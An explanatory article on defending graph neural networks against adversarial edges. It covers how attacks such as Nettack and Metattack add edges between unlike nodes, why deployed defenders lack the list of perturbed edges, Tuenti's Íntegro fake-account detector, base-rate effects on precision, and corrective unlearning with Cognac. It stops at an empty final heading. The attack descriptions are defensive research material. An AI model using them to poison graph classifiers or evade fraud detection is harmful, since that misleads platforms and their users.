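# Defending graph neural networks when the adversarial edges are unknown

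## What is an adversarial edge, and how does it mislead a graph neural network?

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and uses the result to predict something about the node. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls GNNs the default class of model wherever data have relational structure. Their uses include fraud detection, recommendation and drug discovery.

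The predictions of a graph neural network (GNN) depend on the graph's edges, so someone who can add edges can change the predictions. An adversarial edge is one that an attacker added to cause wrong predictions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to high-credit customers to evade the fraud detector. Attackers can also delete edges, and the perturbed set is all the edges they added or deleted. A defender who had this set could undo the attack, but defenders rarely have it, and much of the research on robust GNNs is a search for a substitute. What the substitute must identify depends on what an adversarial edge does inside the model.

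### How a GNN classifies a node

The usual task is node classification with few labels. Cora, a standard benchmark, is a small citation network of 2,708 papers on seven topics, with 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) using the topics of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and tested its predictions on 1,000 others. The GCN classified 81.5% of them correctly, while a comparable neural network that used the words but not the citations classified 55.1% correctly. Using the edges therefore added about 26 percentage points of accuracy, and an attacker who changes edges tries to reduce that gain.

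The edges help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so when a paper's words leave its topic unclear, the words of its neighbours make it easier to classify.

GNNs use message passing to bring in information from a node's neighbours. For every node, each layer aggregates the neighbours' current representations into one summary, then combines that summary with the node's own representation (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*). After one layer, a node's representation reflects its direct neighbours, after two layers it also reflects their neighbours, and so on. Every neighbour contributes because an edge exists, regardless of how that edge got there.

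Written for a single node $i$, one GCN layer computes

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W h_j\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the current representation of node $j$ (in the first layer, its raw features), $N(i)$ is the set containing node $i$ and its neighbours, and $d_i$ is the size of that set. $W$ is a learned matrix applied at every node, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The node's new representation is computed from a weighted sum of the messages $W h_j$ from its neighbourhood. If all the nodes involved have equally many neighbours, each weight is $1/d_i$ and the sum is a plain average. The weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has, so training adjusts $W$ but does not change how much one neighbour counts relative to another.

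Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, made that part learnable. Their graph attention network (GAT) first computes a raw score $e_{ij}$ for each pair of linked nodes from the two nodes' transformed features, using one small neural network for all edges. A softmax over the neighbours then turns the raw scores into attention coefficients:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

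The attention coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of node $j$'s message in the sum at node $i$. Two neighbours with raw scores of 1 and 0 would get coefficients of 0.73 and 0.27. *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) writes both GCN and GAT as a weighted sum whose coefficients add up to one at each node. The two architectures differ only in how they set the coefficients.

The coefficients at each node add up to one, which matters for security because any weight given to a new neighbour is taken from the old ones. The exponential is also never zero, so every edge in a plain GAT carries at least a little weight.

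### Nine neighbours

Suppose a paper has four genuine neighbours. We simplify each neighbour's message to one number, +1 if it points to the paper's true topic and -1 if it points to another topic. For now, we ignore the paper's own words and assume the model decides by the sign of the average. Before any attack, all four messages are +1, so the average is +1 and the model is right.

An attacker now adds five edges to papers that score -1. The average over nine neighbours is

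$$\frac{4 \times (+1) + 5 \times (-1)}{9} = -\frac{1}{9} \approx -0.11$$

and the model assigns the wrong topic. The attacker has not touched the paper's text or any of its four genuine citations.

The same result can be written in terms of weights. If $w$ is the total share of weight on the adversarial edges, the outcome is $(1 - w) - w = 1 - 2w$. Equal weights give $w = 5/9$. The model gets this node right exactly when $w$ is below one half, whether because there are fewer adversarial edges or because each of them has a smaller coefficient.

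If the paper's own words count as one more +1 message, five adversarial edges produce only a tie, and the attacker needs a sixth. Real models are more complicated because representations have many dimensions, neighbours rarely all send the same message, and with two layers the misleading information can come from beyond a node's immediate neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that an attacker can change a node's prediction without altering that node's own attributes or edges, because changes elsewhere reach it through its neighbours.

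### Poisoning, evasion and the budget

A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains on it. An evasion attack changes the graph after the model has trained on a clean graph, meaning one that is assumed to contain no attacker's changes. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

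$$\max_{\tilde{A} \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A}, X), y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde{A}, X), y\big)$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones that shows which nodes share an edge, and $\tilde{A}$ is the same matrix after the attack. $X$ holds the node features, $y$ the labels, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $\Phi(A)$ the set of graphs that the attacker may produce. The attacker looks for the graph that most harms a model trained on that same graph. In an evasion attack, the model is trained on the clean $A$ and its parameters $\theta^*$ stay fixed, which makes the attacker's problem easier.

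In node classification, poisoning is often a more realistic assumption than evasion, which is the more familiar setting for image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) explains that the unlabelled nodes usually sit in the same graph as the labelled ones, so the model trains on a graph that already contains any changes the attacker made. Evasion fits models that are applied to new nodes or whole new graphs after training.

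Attacks also differ in their aim. In a targeted (or local) attack, the attacker tries to make the network misclassify one chosen node, such as a fraudster's account. In a global (or untargeted) attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes. Both kinds of attack have a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edges the attacker may change. For global attacks, researchers usually state the budget as a percentage of all edges. In the version of Cora that Jin and colleagues use, 5% is 253 edges. For targeted attacks, the budget tends to scale with the target's number of neighbours.

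The budget is a rough way to keep the attack from being noticed. Zügner and colleagues thought that limiting the number of changes was too weak for this, so they also required that the distribution of neighbour counts across the graph pass a statistical test for being unchanged.

### Nettack, Metattack and PGD

An attacker who can change $\Delta$ edges in a graph with $N$ nodes has on the order of $N^{2\Delta}$ possible attacks, which is too many to search even when $\Delta$ is small. Practical attacks therefore approximate the best one, and tests of defences often use the following three.

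Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is a targeted attack on one node. It maximises the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class, using a simplified GCN to estimate both. At each step, it makes the single change to an edge or node feature that increases this difference most.

Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack that maximises a model's error after training. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and computes how changing each entry would affect the loss after training.

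The third attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a general optimisation method that *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) applied to edges. The attack replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to change each edge with a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts all these numbers together to worsen the model's predictions, and after each step it brings them back within the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the numbers as probabilities of changing each edge; the attack samples several graphs from them and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget.

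None of these is new, but they have not gone out of use: *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack.

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on a variant of Cora with 2,810 papers, attacking nodes that their simplified model had classified correctly and retraining a GCN after each attack. The share of targets that the GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. The budget was the target's number of neighbours plus two. This is generous, since in the nine-neighbour example it is just enough to outvote all the genuine neighbours and the node itself. But the budget does not explain the whole result, because a baseline that linked the targets to randomly chosen nodes of other classes still left 0.61 of them correct. The attacker's choice of wrong neighbours evidently matters a great deal. One possible reason is that the GCN formula gives a new neighbour with few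 links of its own a large weight, because its $d_j$ is small.

Well-connected nodes were only slightly harder to attack. After Nettack, the network correctly classified 0.3% of targets with at most five neighbours and 5% of those with more than a hundred. The attack was less effective when it could not alter the target directly and had to work through five of its neighbours. In that case, the network still classified 67% of targets correctly.

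For Metattack, Jin and colleagues trained several models on attacked versions of Cora, with a random 10% of the nodes as training data, and averaged over five runs:

| Budget (% of edges) | Edges added | Edges deleted | GCN accuracy (%) | GAT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 226 | 27 | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 408 | 98 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| 15 | 604 | 156 | 54.9 | 52.6 |
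| 20 | 788 | 245 | 48.7 | 45.3 |
| 25 | 981 | 287 | 38.4 | 38.5 |

At the larger budgets, using the graph does more harm than good. Zügner and Günnemann likewise report that their attack can push GNNs below a simple baseline that ignores the links altogether. GAT (last column) can in principle give an adversarial neighbour a tiny coefficient, yet it did no better than GCN on Cora. Evidently, a model that can down-weight bad edges also needs some signal during training about which edges are bad.

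### Why attackers add edges, and why between unlike nodes

Most of the changes in the table are additions, including 89% of those at the 5% budget. On Citeseer, another citation network, Metattack added 181 edges and deleted 2 at the same budget.

The nine-neighbour example shows part of the reason. Deleting edges doesn't help the attacker there, because removing one, two or three of the four genuine edges leaves the average of the rest at +1. Deletion helps only where a neighbourhood is already mixed. An attacker also has far more edges to add than to delete. Cora has about 3.7 million possible pairs of papers, of which 5,429 are linked. For a paper with four neighbours, an attacker could delete four edges or add about 2,700.

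Attacks also delete edges, especially as the budget grows and the most useful additions run out. On Cora, the share of additions drops to 77% at the 25% budget. On Polblogs, a much denser network of political blogs, it drops to 60%. A defence that only looks for edges to remove can therefore miss a substantial part of the perturbed set, because the deleted edges are no longer in the graph.

Harmful edges bring in messages from another class, whereas an edge to a paper on the same topic would only add another +1. Jin and colleagues compared the nodes at the two ends of each edge that Metattack added or deleted at the 5% budget. Most of the added edges joined nodes with different labels and very dissimilar features, while most of the deleted edges had joined similar nodes with the same label. Both kinds of change reduce the homophily that the GNN relies on.

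Metattack tends to link nodes with dissimilar features, but its objective doesn't require this. It does so because links between classes do damage, and nodes of different classes tend to have different features. An attacker with a reason to avoid dissimilar links can try to. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes changes to the graph against one model, usually an undefended one, and then applies them to another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the changes with full knowledge of the defence under test. Metattack in its usual form is a transfer attack, and its tendency to link dissimilar nodes arose against a model that didn't filter out such links. Mujkanovic and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks undid much of the robustness reported in earlier papers, note that an attacker who knows of such a filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

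## Why does a deployed defender not know which edges are adversarial?

Some GNN defences work only if they are given the set of perturbed edges. In a benchmark, the experimenter can easily supply this set, having carried out the attack and kept a copy of the original graph. A company that suspects an attack on its own graph has only the current version, so it can't compare it with the original to find which edges changed.

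### The assumption, stated exactly

With $A$ and $\tilde{A}$ again standing for the adjacency matrix before and after the attack, the perturbed set is

$$P = \{(i,j) : \tilde{A}_{ij} \neq A_{ij}\}$$

The adversarial edges are the pairs in $P$ with $\tilde{A}_{ij} = 1$, and the deleted edges are the pairs with $\tilde{A}_{ij} = 0$. A defence assumes knowledge of the perturbed set if it needs $P$, or part of it, in addition to the attacked graph, the node features and the training labels. $P$ can enter as an input to:

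- a training loss $\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta; \tilde{A}) + \lambda R(\theta; \tilde{A}, P)$, where $R$ penalises the model for giving weight to the adversarial edges in $P$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty;
- a deletion step, which removes the adversarial edges in $P$ from $\tilde{A}$ before training;
- a correction $U(\theta, S, \tilde{A})$, which repairs a model that has already trained on the attacked graph, given a list $S \subseteq P$.

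*Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a loss of this kind in its model PA-GNN, where the penalty lowers the attention coefficients of adversarial edges. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) defines the correction and requires the known part $S$ to be representative of the whole perturbed set.

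An experimenter can use $P$ to grade a defence afterwards, for example by counting how many adversarial edges it found. Using $P$ is a problem only when the defence itself receives it.

In a benchmark, anyone can compute $P$ by subtracting $A$ from $\tilde{A}$. For the paper with nine neighbours from the previous section, the experimenter has the four links from before the attack and the nine from after it, and the difference is the five adversarial edges. A deployed defender sees only the nine current links. If the defender knew that exactly five were adversarial, there would be 126 ways to choose them. Without that number there are 512 possibilities, including one in which all nine links are genuine. Deleted edges add more, since the paper could once have had a link to any of the roughly 2,700 papers it doesn't link to now.

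Many different clean graphs could have led to the same attacked graph, and a defender who sees only the attacked graph can't tell which one did. To choose among them, the defender has to assume something about genuine edges, such as homophily, or find evidence outside the graph.

Tang and colleagues concede that it is "unlikely to distinguish exact perturbed edges" from normal ones in a poisoned graph, so they train their penalty on other graphs, which they attack themselves. Zhang and Zitnik (2020) face the same problem in *GNNGUARD*. Their defence, GNNGuard, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. They define the ideal defence as one whose predictions on the attacked graph match those of an ordinary GNN on the clean graph, but note that they can't optimise this directly because they don't have the clean graph.

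The defender may not even know whether an attack took place, so a defence also has to leave accuracy largely intact on a clean graph. Zhang and Zitnik tested this by running five GNNs on four clean graphs with and without GNNGuard, which never changed accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points. Other defences reduce accuracy more. In the experiments of *GARNET* (2022), replacing the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation reduced a GCN's accuracy on clean Cora from 81.4% to 73.9%.

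### Where labels could come from

Platforms do catch some attackers, so a defender may have a few labels. In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) describe such labels in unusual detail. They worked with Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 15 million active users. They studied fake accounts rather than attacks on GNNs, but the friendships between fake accounts and real users, which they call attack edges, are a close real-world counterpart of adversarial edges.

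Account takedowns are the most obvious source of labels for adversarial edges. Once a platform confirms that an account is fake, it can label every edge of that account as adversarial. But by then the edges have been in the graph, and perhaps in the training data, since the account made them. Takedowns also don't label edges between two real accounts, such as those an attacker makes through a hijacked account. Boshmaf and colleagues leave hijacked accounts out of their threat model.

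Many takedowns begin with user reports, but these reports are an unreliable way to label accounts as fake. Tuenti received about 16,000 reports a day and estimated that only 5% of the accounts its staff inspected because of them were fake.

Spam filters and similar classifiers find fake accounts by their behaviour, such as how many friend requests they send and how many people accept. The platform trains these classifiers on fakes it has already caught. An attacker can evade them by making new fakes behave more like ordinary users, so the resulting labels over-represent attackers who didn't disguise their fakes this way.

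Tuenti's experience with SybilRank, a detector that uses the friendship graph instead of behaviour, shows how large this bias can be. SybilRank relies on fakes befriending few real users, and ranks accounts by how easily a short random walk from trusted accounts reaches them. When analysts checked its ranking, they found groups of fakes well above the bottom. These fakes had far more friends than the average user's 254, in some cases as many as 539. A list of takedowns drawn from the bottom of the ranking would therefore leave out the accounts with the most attack edges. This seems to me the most serious problem with real labels, because collecting more labels the same way would not fix it.

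Manual review is more reliable but slow. Tuenti had 14 full-time analysts, who compared profile photos with the stated age or address, read posts, looked through friend lists and checked IP addresses. Boshmaf and colleagues estimate that reviewing 20,000 accounts takes about 67 hours, or 12 seconds each. Tuenti's graph had tens of millions of edges. At the same rate, reviewing ten million edges would take about 33,000 hours, more than a year's work for all 14 analysts. An edge probably takes longer to judge than an account, since it has no photo or IP address of its own. Kolipaka and colleagues also call it prohibitively expensive to verify every sample in a large training set.

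The defender can subtract an old snapshot of the graph from the current one, as an experimenter would. Unlike the other sources, a snapshot also shows which edges have disappeared. But the difference includes every genuine change since the snapshot. New members of Tuenti made about 19% of their friendships in the first month and 53% in the first year, so many genuine friendships would be missing from a year-old snapshot. The snapshot must also predate the attack, and the defender doesn't know when the attack began.

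New accounts are a problem for any method that needs time to gather evidence. Boshmaf and colleagues excluded everyone who had joined Tuenti in the previous 30 days, because genuine newcomers have few friends and would have ranked among the fakes. They checked 100 of the excluded accounts by hand and found six fakes, the most successful of which had already befriended 103 people.

Complete edge labels did exist for one small part of Facebook. The graph contained 65 automated accounts and 748 timestamped attack edges. The labels came from an earlier infiltration study in which researchers ran the bots themselves, so they knew which edges were attacks, just as a benchmark's creator knows which adversarial edges they added.

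### Íntegro

Boshmaf and colleagues designed their system, Íntegro, to work without a list of attack edges. It predicts which real users are likely to have accepted a friend request from a fake account, and gives less weight to all of those users' edges. They chose this approach because attackers control only their fake accounts' behavior, not that of the victims.

A classifier first gives each user $v$ a probability $p(v)$ of being a victim. It uses features that are easy to collect, such as the user's number of friends, number of photos, and days since joining. At Tuenti, the training data covered 60,000 real users who had received friend requests from known fakes, and half of these users had accepted. The system therefore still depends on the platform having caught some fakes.

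Íntegro then sets the weight of each edge. If neither user has a $p$ of at least 0.5, the weight stays at 1. Otherwise it is

$$w(u,v) = \min\{1,\; 2\,(1 - \max\{p(u), p(v)\})\}$$

An edge of a user with $p = 0.95$ gets a weight of 0.1. In the last stage, Íntegro spreads a quantity called trust through the graph, starting from accounts that analysts have verified. At each step, an account passes its trust to its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights. The process stops after about $\log_2 n$ steps for $n$ accounts, before much trust has reached the fakes through the low-weight edges. Íntegro then divides each account's trust by its total edge weight and ranks the accounts by the result, which should put the fakes at the bottom.

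The victim classifier was only moderately accurate. Given a random victim and a random non-victim, it scored the victim higher 76% of the time on Tuenti and 70% on Facebook, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions still improved the ranking a good deal. The researchers replayed the Facebook infiltration one attack edge at a time and measured the chance that a random real account ranked above a random fake. This chance stayed above 0.92 for Íntegro but fell towards 0.7 for SybilRank as attack edges accumulated. With random victim predictions, Íntegro did about as well as SybilRank, so the improvement came from the classifier's predictions.

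The researchers also ran both systems on Tuenti's graph of daily active users from February 2014, which had several million accounts. Analysts inspected 100 random accounts from each band of 20,000 at the lower end of the rankings. In the lowest band, 95% of Íntegro's accounts were fake, compared with 43% of SybilRank's. The researchers estimated that Tuenti could find about 19,000 fakes in 67 hours of review with Íntegro, but would need 1,267 hours with user reports.

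These are strong results for a deployed system, but they concern accounts, not edges. Íntegro is a crude way to label edges because it reduces the weight of a predicted victim's genuine friendships as much as that of the friendship with the fake. This matters less for ranking accounts, since trust can reach a real user by many routes. Both Íntegro and SybilRank ranked accounts poorly when fakes had befriended trusted accounts or people close to them, and SybilRank was slightly better at short distances from the trusted accounts.

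### Precision, recall and the base rate

The 95% at Tuenti is a precision. Three quantities describe how well a detector finds adversarial edges:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged edges that are adversarial.
- **Recall** is the share of adversarial edges that the detector flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of genuine edges that the detector flags.

A detector's precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all edges that are adversarial. Suppose a graph has 100,000 edges, of which 1,000 are adversarial, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 900 of the adversarial edges and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine ones. Although both of the detector's rates sound good, only 15% of the 5,850 edges it flags are adversarial.

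For a base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The table applies the same detector to graphs of 100,000 edges with different base rates.

| Adversarial edges | Adversarial edges flagged | Genuine edges flagged | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 4,995 | 2 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 4,950 | 15 |
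| 5,000 (5%) | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49 |
| 20,000 (20%) | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82 |

Benchmarks often use the high base rates near the bottom of this table. Zhang and Zitnik and *GARNET* both report results for Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges. A detector that flags mostly adversarial edges in such a test could flag mostly legitimate ones on a platform where one edge in a thousand is adversarial. At a base rate of 1%, the detector above would need a false-positive rate of 0.9% to reach 50% precision, and 0.1% to reach 90%.

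Even very good detectors of fake accounts have this problem. Boshmaf and colleagues cite a classifier for the Chinese network RenRen with 99% recall and a 0.7% false-positive rate, and Facebook's 2014 estimate that up to 1.2% of its monthly users were undesirable accounts. If 1.2% of a network's accounts were fake and its classifier were that good, more than a third of the accounts flagged would be genuine.

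How much low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged edges. Deletion can work even when precision is low. In the nine-neighbour example, the 90%/5% detector would leave on average 3.8 of the four genuine edges and 0.5 of the five adversarial ones, and the model would usually recover the right topic. This assumes that false removals are spread evenly across the graph, but they probably fall more often on genuine edges that look unusual, such as citations between fields, and some nodes would lose most of their useful neighbours. Low precision does more harm to a loss or correction that takes $P$ as input, since 85% of the edges on its list would be genuine and it would learn to penalise them.

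A deployed defender can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged edges, as Tuenti's analysts did with accounts. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many adversarial edges the detector missed. In the example with 1,000 adversarial edges, the detector leaves 94,150 edges unflagged, and 100 of them are adversarial. A reviewer who checked 1,000 unflagged edges at random would find about one adversarial edge. The researchers at Tuenti did not report recall for Íntegro's deployment, since they could not label every account.

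### What benchmark settings reveal about the attack

Defences usually have adjustable settings, such as the similarity below which to delete an edge. If the experimenter tunes these settings against the same attack used in the test, the defence uses information about that attack, even without a list of the adversarial edges.

*Crypto'Graph* (2023), which studies defences for two parties who hold separate graphs, plots GNN accuracy against the similarity threshold for deleting links, both without an attack and under several attacks. Accuracy varies with the threshold, and the plots show which value is best. A deployed defender can't draw them, because measuring accuracy requires the labels that the defender is trying to predict. In some cases, deleting dissimilar links gave better accuracy than the clean graph, which is encouraging for a defender who is unsure whether an attack took place.

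*Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) chose settings separately for every combination of classifier, attack and method of selecting training nodes. The tuning score combined performance before the attack with how confidently the model classified ten random targets after five changes to the graph. Each classifier therefore had settings suited to the attack it would face. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers at their best, but it makes the results optimistic as a forecast for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

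*GARNET* gives the defences somewhat less information about the attack. It tuned the competing defences against attacks with a small budget and kept the same settings for larger ones, so the settings suited an attack but not the budget used in the main results. Zhang and Zitnik set GNNGuard's pruning threshold to 0.5 in every experiment and did not tune it to the attack.

Knowing the attack rate would help a defence more directly. A defence that deletes the $k$ most suspicious edges works best when $k$ is close to the number of adversarial edges. An experimenter knows this number, but a platform doesn't. None of the tuning procedures just described gives the defence the test attack's budget.

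A defence with a fixed threshold can still depend on knowledge of an attack, because the idea behind the defence may come from studying one. Mujkanovic and colleagues observe that researchers often look for a property that separates clean from adversarial edges, and often use the edges of a single attack, such as Nettack, to do so. GNNGuard, for example, relies on the known tendency of attacks to link dissimilar nodes.

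Tang and colleagues tuned their settings on the attacked graph, using labelled nodes set aside for this purpose, called validation nodes. A deployed defender could do the same, since the attacked graph is the one the defender has. But this works only if the attack measurably affects the validation nodes. In their test with Nettack, they attacked 500 nodes and divided them among the training, validation and test sets. If the attacker had targeted only a single fraudster's account, accuracy on the validation nodes would probably have barely changed, leaving the defender no signal for choosing settings that resist the attack.

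The labels of the validation nodes must also be correct. In most of these benchmarks they are, because Metattack and similar attacks change edges and leave labels alone. On a platform, an attacker may be able to influence the labels too. Boshmaf and colleagues describe a "boiling-frog" attack, in which fake accounts introduce abusive behaviour so gradually that a classifier learns to tolerate it with each retraining. Tuenti relied on manual checks for the accounts from which Íntegro spreads trust, and its analysts verified 0.05% of the accounts in each community.

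## How much does it help to know some of the adversarial edges?

Suppose a defender has a complete and correct list of the adversarial edges. If an evasion attack only added edges, the list is enough to undo it. The model was trained on the clean graph, so the attack did not change its parameters. Deleting every edge on the list restores the clean input, and the predictions return to what they were before the attack.

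Deleting adversarial edges after a poisoning attack repairs the graph, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, which were learned from a graph that contained those edges. The defender also has to retrain the model on the repaired graph or correct its parameters directly.

Edges that the attacker deleted do not return in either case, because a list of adversarial edges doesn't show which genuine edges are missing.

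### Deleting some of the five edges

In the nine-neighbour example, five adversarial edges outvote four genuine ones, and the average is -0.11. If the defender knows two of the five adversarial edges and deletes them, the average becomes

$$\frac{4 - 3}{7} = \frac{1}{7} \approx +0.14$$

and the model is right again, even though three adversarial edges remain. Now suppose the defender's list also contains two genuine edges by mistake. Deleting all four gives

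$$\frac{2 - 3}{5} = -0.20$$

which undoes the repair and leaves the average further below zero than before the defender did anything.

In general, if the defender deletes $k$ adversarial edges and $m$ genuine ones, the model is right when $4 - m > 5 - k$, so $k$ must exceed $m$ by at least two. For example, the model is still right if the defender deletes all five adversarial edges and three of the four genuine ones.

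Deletion only helps a node if the list contains enough of that node's own adversarial edges. Imagine a graph with many papers in the same position, and a list that holds a random share of all adversarial edges and no genuine ones. A paper recovers if at least two of its five adversarial edges are on the list:

| Share of adversarial edges on the list (%) | Papers that recover (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
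| 25 | 37 |
| 50 | 81 |
| 80 | 99 |

If the defender knows 5% of the adversarial edges, deleting them barely helps. To do better, the defender needs a method that uses the known edges to undo the effect of the unknown ones.

### Corrective unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Its original purpose was privacy, for example when a user asks a company to erase their data. In that setting the developer knows exactly what to remove, and the ideal result is a model retrained without that data.

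Corrective unlearning, which Goel and colleagues formulated in 2024, applies unlearning to manipulated data when the developer has found only part of it. Retraining on the remaining data is no longer the ideal, because the new model would still learn from the manipulated data that nobody has found. Kolipaka and colleagues therefore also compare their results with an oracle, a model trained on data without manipulation.

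Outside graphs, partial lists of the manipulated data have not worked well. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing corrective methods degrade quickly when the developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data, and they fail against adversarial corruption or large-scale poisoning. Results also depend on how much data was manipulated. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where attackers planted a trigger that controlled the classifier's output. At a corruption rate of 2%, an unlearning method called Potion reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 2.3% and kept the model's utility score at 95.3%. At 10%, it still disabled the trigger, but utility fell to 18.2%.

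Kolipaka and colleagues report that their method, Cognac, can remove the effect of an attack on a GNN when the developer has identified only 5% of the manipulated nodes or edges.

### How Cognac works

Cognac takes the attacked graph, the trained model and the list of known adversarial edges. It converts the list into a set of nodes, $V_f$, which contains both endpoints of every known edge.

Cognac then looks for the nodes that $V_f$ affects most. In a GNN with $n$ layers, a node can influence only nodes up to $n$ links away, which narrows the search. Cognac inverts the features of every node in $V_f$, so that a paper appears to contain exactly the words it lacked. It runs the model on both the original and inverted features, and selects the nodes whose class scores change most. Kolipaka (2025), in *Corrective Unlearning For Graph Neural Networks*, a master's thesis on the method, explains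 that this search can also pick out manipulated nodes that are not on the list. In defence slides with the same title, Kolipaka puts the selected share at 2–10% and reports that using only these nodes works as well as using the whole neighbourhood.

The next step changes the model's parameters with a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of representations together and pushes others apart. For an affected node $v$, Cognac picks a neighbour $p$ outside $V_f$ and a node $n$ inside it, and minimises

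$$\mathcal{L} = -\log s(z_v^\top z_p) - \log s(-z_v^\top z_n), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the model's representation of node $v$, and the product $z_v^\top z_p$ is large when the two representations point in the same direction. If both products are 0, the loss is 1.39. If training moves the first to +2 and the second to -2, the loss falls to 0.25. The loss doesn't use labels, so this step works even when some are wrong.

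Cognac alternates the contrastive step with gradient ascent and descent. It uses descent, as in ordinary training, to fit the labels of the remaining training nodes better. On $V_f$ it uses ascent, which makes the model fit the labels worse, to unlearn wrong labels. Too much ascent would also destroy useful knowledge, so ascent and descent have separate optimisers, and ascent usually has a lower learning rate.

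The ascent step doesn't suit adversarial edges. An attacker who only adds edges doesn't change any labels, so the nodes in $V_f$ are papers with correct labels that the model should remember. In a December 2024 version of their paper, Kolipaka and colleagues report that automatic tuning set the ascent rate to nearly zero in the edge experiments. So for edges, Cognac consists mostly of the contrastive step and further training on the other nodes.

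The contrastive step has a related weakness. Both endpoints of a known adversarial edge are in $V_f$, so the loss pushes the victim's genuine neighbours away from both the victim and the node at the other end of that edge.

Kolipaka and colleagues attribute the method's success on short lists to its search for affected nodes. Some of the selected nodes have adversarial edges that the defender hasn't found, and the contrastive step draws these nodes back towards their other neighbours. Sharing the same parameters across all nodes probably also helps, because a change that separates two classes near the known edges can separate them elsewhere in the graph.

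### Does the 5% result hold for edges?

In the edge experiments, the attacker chooses two classes and links random pairs of nodes, one from each class, which blurs the difference between them. Kolipaka and colleagues list such attacks for nine datasets, with additions ranging from 0.8% of the existing edges on a network of Amazon computer products to 34% on PubMed, a citation network. On CS, a network of computer scientists who wrote papers together, the attacker added 1.83%, or about 3,000 edges, so knowing 5% of the attack means knowing about 150 edges.

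Kolipaka and colleagues plot their main measure, a GCN's accuracy on test nodes from the two attacked classes, against the share of the attack that the defender has identified. They report that with 5% identified, Cognac recovers most of the lost accuracy and beats retraining, both for adversarial edges and for an attack that swaps the labels of two classes.

The claim covers edges, but much of the supporting evidence comes from swapped labels, including the tests on GAT and the largest dataset and those with very long lists. On GAT with 5% identified, SCRUB, an older method designed for data without a graph, did about as well as Cognac.

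The label attack also gives the clearest figures on partial knowledge. On CoraFull, a larger version of Cora with 70 classes, swapping labels reduced accuracy on the two attacked classes to 42.0%, compared with 73.0% for the oracle. Cognac raised accuracy to 67.8% when a quarter of the mislabelled nodes were identified, which closes more than four fifths of the gap, and to only 69.3% when all of them were identified.

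That small gain fits a wider pattern in which accuracy on the attacked classes sometimes fell as the defender identified more of the attack. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that removing many nodes or edges changes what the remaining nodes receive from their neighbours, so the model has to work with inputs unlike those it trained on. For wrong labels, an easy remedy is to keep the mislabelled nodes in the graph and unlearn only their features and labels. Cognac reached 77.2% this way with the full list. This isn't an option for adversarial edges, because the edge itself is the manipulation.

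Retraining avoids the mismatch. If the attacker only added edges and the defender knows all of them, a model retrained on the repaired graph has the same training data as the oracle and should match it. Cognac's advantage in that case is speed, and Kolipaka and colleagues describe it as eight times more efficient than retraining. When only 5% of the adversarial edges are known, retraining is much less attractive because the new model still learns from the other 95% of them.

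### Why earlier methods fail with the whole list

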